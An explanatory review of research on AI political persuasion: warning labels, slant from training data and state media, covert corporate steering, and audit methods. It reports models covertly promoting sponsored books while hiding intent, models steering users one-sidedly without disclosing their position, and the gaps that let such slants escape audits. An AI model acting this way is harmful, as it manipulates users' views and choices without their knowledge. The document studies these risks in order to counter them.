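A brief lesson that doesn't depend on the campaign's cooperation may protect users nearly as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before chatting with a model, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that models can have goals other than accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

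Without a warning, opinions moved about 8.4 points toward the model's side. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the shift by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). The result from the second experiment alone was borderline, so much of the precision comes from pooling the two.

Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take, and this had no detectable extra effect. That may be because a model that argues openly reveals its side in its first reply. Telling people which side a chatbot favors might be more useful when it only leans slightly or leaves things out, but the experiment didn't test a chatbot like that.

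### Why some warnings work and others don't

The table shows how much each message changed persuasion, as a percentage of the shift without that message. The percentages for the two AI labels and for the chatbot's instructions are rough conversions from points.

| What people were told | Study | Change in persuasion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert AI wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | +1% | −18% to +20% |
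| The chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 0% | −19% to +20% |
| Its training data is skewed against your party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | −23% | −35% to −9% |
| The same, plus facts about Altman | DiGiuseppe and Robison | −28% | −40% to −16% |
| AI can have motives and be selective | Orchinik and Rand | −46% | −58% to −33% |
| The chatbot's aim and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | −54% | −73% to −35% |

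Researchers have tested the content of the message most directly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared a label with a disclosure of intent using the same chatbot, and DiGiuseppe and Robison compared a general notice with a partisan one. The rest of the ranking is only suggestive because the experiments used different models, topics and measures.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning described bias as a flaw that developers try to fix, while Orchinik and Rand's described a model that might have a motive. People may read more critically when they suspect a motive than when they expect honest mistakes. That would explain why only the second warning worked so well, but neither team tested the other's wording.

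Timing explains less of the difference in results, since the successful warnings and the failed AI labels both came before the conversation. In a study of writing assistants by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warnings failed whether they came before or after the writing. None of the conversation experiments in the table compared an early warning with a late one.

A more promising explanation is that warned users seem to argue with a chatbot, whereas someone accepting a phrase from a writing assistant has no one to argue with. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who read the longer warning wrote more and disputed more of what the chatbot wrote, and the British participants who saw the chatbot's instructions reported more counterarguing. But the researchers only measured how much people argued, so they can't show that arguing caused the resistance.

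Users also have little reason to resist a model that agrees with them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. One banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and another added that this could harm their relationships. Both banners lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust, but neither reliably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

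Everyone in that experiment talked with the flattering chatbot, so it doesn't show how much the chatbot influenced people in the first place. If the effect was small, the warnings could have reduced it modestly without the study detecting the change. A better test of the explanation would give the same warning to separate groups who argue with a model, read its message, write with its help or hear it agree with them, all on the same topic.

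Warnings may also make people distrust good information. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but DiGiuseppe and Robison's longer warning lowered it by 0.10 SD. It also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. Neither experiment compared true arguments with false ones, so it is unclear whether these warnings make people more discerning or just harder to persuade.

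### When nobody knows about the slant

The most effective disclosure in these experiments quoted the chatbot's instructions, but a model whose slant comes from state media in its training data may have no such instruction to quote. A developer unaware of the slant can honestly say only that the model may be biased in some direction, which is close to DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice.

A developer could also test its model and still miss a slant. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) put 220 contested questions to six models and made each model pick a side. In new conversations, a user who leaned one way asked for help with the same questions. When the user leaned against the model's side, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards it. Of all the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% didn't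 disclose that the model favoured a side.

Yet all six models argued at nearly full strength for whichever side they were asked to defend. Developers' tests of political balance often use such requests, so they could miss the steering. The models pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral questions as on public policy, and Pradhan and colleagues found no comparable public test for moral advice.

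Pradhan and colleagues want models to disclose when their own position shapes their advice. In the three open models they examined, they could detect from the model's internal activity whether it had picked the user's side. A developer might use such a signal to prompt a disclosure. But the method requires the model to choose between two stated positions, so it could miss a slant that comes from leaving out a fact or a third option.

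A single label such as "leans left" would also be wrong for some users. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in the US, the UK and Australia. When the researchers replaced a contested term with the other side's term but kept the substance of the question the same, open models switched the side they supported in 16.9% of matched pairs and closed models in 4.2%. Two users who ask about the same tax under different names could therefore need opposite warnings.

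The right warning could also depend on the language of the question. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that switching models changes the size of the language gap but doesn't remove it. People who speak languages with little text online are the least able to compare their answers with the English ones, and a developer that tests its model mainly in English won't know what to warn them about.

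## What follows when a persuasive model is also slanted?

For a slant to change public opinion, something has to shift a model's answers, the shifted answers have to reach users, and those users have to change their minds. Researchers have mostly measured these steps separately, with different models and in different countries. Multiplying the measured effects gives a rough idea of how large the total effect could be.

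### The arithmetic

The average change across all of a model's users is the product of two numbers:

average shift = share of users reached × average effect on those reached

In an invented example, a model has 100 million users, and 5% of them discuss a plan for free bus travel with it before a referendum. All 5 million get answers slanted in favour of the plan, and the answers persuade 3% of them, or 150,000 people, to switch from opposing it to supporting it. This raises support among all users by 0.15 percentage points (5% × 3%). If every user voted, the gap between the two sides would change by twice that, or 0.3 points.

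The example assumes that the 3 in 100 is a net figure, compared with what the same people would have thought after a balanced answer. It also assumes that the change lasts until polling day and that people who ask about buses vote as often as everyone else. It ignores anything users pass on to their friends, which would make the effect larger, and any reply from the plan's opponents, which would make it smaller.

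The result depends heavily on the size of the effect on each person. In the eight-week experiment, stealth persuasion changed roughly 2 votes in 100 among the people it reached, with a margin of error that includes zero, while one open conversation changed 21 in 100. Using 21 in the bus example would give just over a million switches.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar calculation, based partly on real data. The team ran an ad on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. It reached 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages. At that rate, an ad shown to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. In the team's survey experiment on college tuition for immigrants, an effect of about 5 percentage points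 remained after a month, so they estimated a gain of 57,000 votes, or about 0.04 percentage points among everyone who saw the ad.

The estimate assumes that a chatbot persuades people who click on an ad as well as it persuades survey participants. Chen and colleagues also asked 12 experts how well survey results for video ads carry over to the real world. Their median answer was that the real effect would be 14% as large as the survey effect, and their answers ranged from 1% to 60%. If the 14% ratio also held for chatbots, the gain would be about 8,000 votes.

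### When slants add up and when they cancel

In the bus example, everyone who switches moves in the same direction because all the users get the same slant. The table splits the 100 million users between two models and leaves the other invented numbers unchanged.

| Models | Switches in favour | Switches against | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same slant, 50 million users each | 150,000 | 0 | 150,000 |
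| Opposite slants, 50 million users each | 75,000 | 75,000 | 0 |
| Opposite slants, 70 and 30 million users | 105,000 | 45,000 | 60,000 |

Competition between AI companies therefore limits the total effect only if their models lean in different directions. With equal and opposite slants, the average would stay the same, but 150,000 people would still have changed sides because of the chatbot they happened to use. If people chose a chatbot slanted toward their own politics, opposite slants could also push the two camps further apart.

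Existing models share some slants. Every model that Aldahoul and colleagues tested fell on the Democratic side in a survey of voters' policy views, and every model that Guey and colleagues tested gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English. Similar training text is one likely cause. Chatbots that search the web may also draw on the same few publishers.

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared how often AI systems cited news outlets with how much traffic the outlets received. It used a standard index of market concentration, which squares each owner's share and adds up the results, so a few large owners produce a high number. Citations were 1.11 to 1.79 times as concentrated as traffic. The difference was greatest in countries where many owners now share the audience, so those countries have the most variety to lose if readers follow the citations.

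The AI systems also tended to cite a country's state-controlled outlets more when the question was in that country's language. A citation doesn't show that the answer adopted the outlet's view. But if several chatbots rely on the same state outlets, switching chatbots protects users from slant less than they might expect given the number of companies.

### What a hidden source adds

Waight and colleagues argue that language models "launder" propaganda. A reader of a state newspaper can see who published it and discount it. When a model repeats the newspaper's account in its own words, the reader sees only what looks like a neutral summary. They fear that this makes state media more persuasive, and that governments will publish more of it once they see that it affects models.

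Hiding the source may add less than this argument suggests, because many readers overlook a visible source. In *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (Betzer, Booth and colleagues, 2025), 2,555 Americans saw posts from state media, some with the small grey "state-affiliated media" tag that Twitter used in 2022. On a four-point scale, people rated false claims at 1.96 with a tag and 1.92 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 15% to 31% correctly recalled the tag, depending on which tag it was. Earlier studies with more prominent labels found that people believed the posts less, so the source matters when people notice it.

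Propaganda can also work on people who know where it comes from. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of pro-China videos on TikTok, cites research in 19 countries that found watching CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster, changed attitudes toward China. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst found that a chatbot persuaded Americans about equally well whether they introduced it as Chinese or American, although their test could have missed a modest difference.

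Reach may be a bigger advantage for a state than secrecy. Few people outside China read its party newspapers, but someone who asks ChatGPT about the National People's Congress in Chinese may get an answer shaped by those papers. The model increases the share of people who see the state's account, even if that account is no more convincing than before. Secrecy probably matters most for people who distrust their own government's media but trust a foreign chatbot.

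An institution can also lend credibility to misleading claims that its chatbot repeats. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes how someone could target a referendum by flooding the web with misleading pages, which a public information chatbot would then find and cite. A voter who would ignore an unknown website might believe the same claim from an official service.

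Whether governments will publish more text depends on what they would gain from it. The Llama experiment shows that scripted news can change a model trained on little Chinese text, but not how much another million articles would change a model already trained on a great deal of scripted news. In a language with little text online, each article probably has more effect, but most of the people it reaches live under the same government and already hear its message.

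The most direct test of the laundering argument would be to show people the same state-written account, telling some that it came from a state newspaper and others that it came from a chatbot. None of the experiments described here did this.

### Who gains influence?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about who controls the models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the revised version of their comparison of models with debaters and canvassers, they suggest that expert-level persuasion could concentrate influence in two ways. Rich companies, campaigns and states may get better access to the most capable models. Even if everyone has equal access, developers could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

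They also describe how the opposite could happen. Cheap persuasion might help a small charity compete with a large one, and people might learn something from conversations full of facts. But participants in their experiments were poor judges of whether a persuader's claims were accurate. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

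The cost of finding an audience weakens the case that cheap models will help small groups. In another test by Chen and colleagues, $199.74 of advertising produced 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68 in total, of which only about 5 cents paid for the model's text. A charity with free access to the best model might match a richer rival's effect per person, but it would still have to pay nearly all of that cost, and the rival could buy many more conversations.

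A developer already has an audience, and can also influence how well its model argues for each side. Suppose, in another invented example, that two campaigns use the same model and each reach a different 5 million people. If the model persuades 3 in 100 people for the first campaign and 2 in 100 for the second, the first gains 150,000 people and the second gains 100,000. The developer has given the first campaign a 50,000-person advantage without refusing to work for either.

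There is some evidence that developers have this kind of power. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote conspiracy theories, while three rival models usually agreed to do so. In the study of feminism, GPT-4o was more persuasive on one side than the other, though better arguments on that side could explain the difference. Neither study shows a developer using this power to help a campaign.

State media in training data give influence to governments that neither pay for access to a model nor control its developer. Giving campaigns equal access wouldn't prevent this, and neither would a promise of neutrality from a developer that didn't know about the slant.

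### Is covert steering too weak to matter?

Velez and colleagues give three reasons to worry less about a company that secretly tells its chatbot to influence users: the instruction has little effect, outsiders can detect it by testing the chatbot's answers, and a company that gets caught may lose customers.

The small effect may not carry over to subjects that users raise themselves. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book with a chatbot's help. A random fifth of the displayed books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. When the researchers told the model to promote these books and hide its intent, people chose one 40.7% of the time.

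The model was substantially less persuasive when it had to hide its intent to promote the books, but people still chose sponsored books about twice as often as chance would predict. A choice of book is easier to influence than a political opinion, and the conversations didn't detectably increase the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a $1 bonus. But these users had come for a recommendation, while most users in the eight-week experiment were doing something else when the chatbot mentioned basic income.

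A slant from training data works more like the book recommendation, because it appears when someone asks about the subject. But few conversations are about politics, and Aldahoul and colleagues found no effect from the differences between ordinary models' slants. The small effect in the eight-week experiment is therefore only partly reassuring about training data.

The commercial argument applies even less to slant that comes from training data. A company that orders covert steering risks a scandal if the instruction leaks, but with this kind of slant there may be no instruction to leak. Unhappy users also can't escape it by switching to a rival that learned from the same text. Removing the slant costs money, so a company that cares only about profit may leave it alone until customers complain.

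### Auditing a slant nobody ordered

Velez and colleagues propose that independent auditors regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers have become more political. This should work well for a sudden change like the one to Grok in May 2025. It would work less well if a company steered only certain users, because auditors see only the answers their own accounts receive. It also can't detect a slant that was there from the start, because there is no earlier, unslanted version for comparison.

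Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, instead compare a model with its competitors. They put the same questions to eight chatbots and use a separate program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, they calculate the average distance between the suspected model's answer and the others. A high average across many questions means that the model tends to answer differently from its competitors. A judge model also scores the answers for signs such as evasion and one-sided framing.

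DeepSeek's own service stood out on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, but the same model running on Amazon's servers did not. Neither stood out on 100 questions about US politics. Meta's chatbot stood out on questions about Meta, but the downloadable version of its model did not. The method is therefore good at finding what one company has added to its own service.

An audit that compares models with one another can't detect a slant they all share. If eight models describe a parliament in the same official phrases, none will stand out. Arbabi and Kerschbaum say they aim to find behaviour unique to one provider, and that a different set of competitors could change the result. An auditor also has to suspect that answers on a subject are slanted before testing it.

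*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high, using 1,200 answers from each model in each language. In Simplified Chinese, it classified 6.83% of DeepSeek's answers and 4.83% of OpenAI's as containing Chinese propaganda. OpenAI's figure was only 0.17% in English, so an auditor who compared the models only in Chinese might see a modest problem in DeepSeek's model and miss the one in OpenAI's.

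Comparing languages can therefore reveal a slant that competitors share. But this method uses the English answers as its standard, and those answers may also be slanted.

Auditors can check a chatbot's sources as well as its answers. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* recommends recording which sources a chatbot cites and how trustworthy they are. This could expose a chatbot that relies on state outlets, but propaganda also appears elsewhere. *SWARM* (2026) collected 2,183 search results in nine languages and found that a list of known propaganda outlets missed most of the pages supporting Russian propaganda narratives, because mainstream sites carried those narratives too. Checking sources may also fail to detect a slant that comes from training, since there may be no citation to check.

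A developer can also act before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They argue that most Russian text on the web comes from Russia, where the law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, so unfiltered data would contain far too much of the state's account. Filtering is a political choice too, since someone has to decide which governments' text to remove. It also can't restore what critics would have written without censorship.

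The best substitute for an unslanted earlier version would be for the developer to run a comparison like the Llama experiment on its own data. The developer could train two small models, one with the suspect text and one without, and compare their answers.

### The missing link

No study described here traces a real actor's influence on a model all the way to a measured change in the model's users. Waight and colleagues traced state text into training data and showed that such text can change a small model's answers, but they didn't measure whether those answers changed readers' minds. Fisher, Velez and their colleagues measured changes in users, but they had set the slant themselves.

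Combining the two kinds of result doesn't fill the gap. The Llama experiment measured how often answers became more favourable, not by how much, so its result can't be used in the calculation. In addition, most of the persuasion experiments took place in the US and Britain, while the strongest evidence of state influence concerns answers in Chinese.

A university team could test both steps together by repeating the Llama experiment and then randomly assigning Chinese-speaking volunteers to ask one of the resulting models about Chinese politics. The difference between the groups' opinions afterwards would show how much the scripted news had changed people's minds through the model. To estimate the effect on the public, the team would still need to know how many people ask such questions and how long the change lasts.
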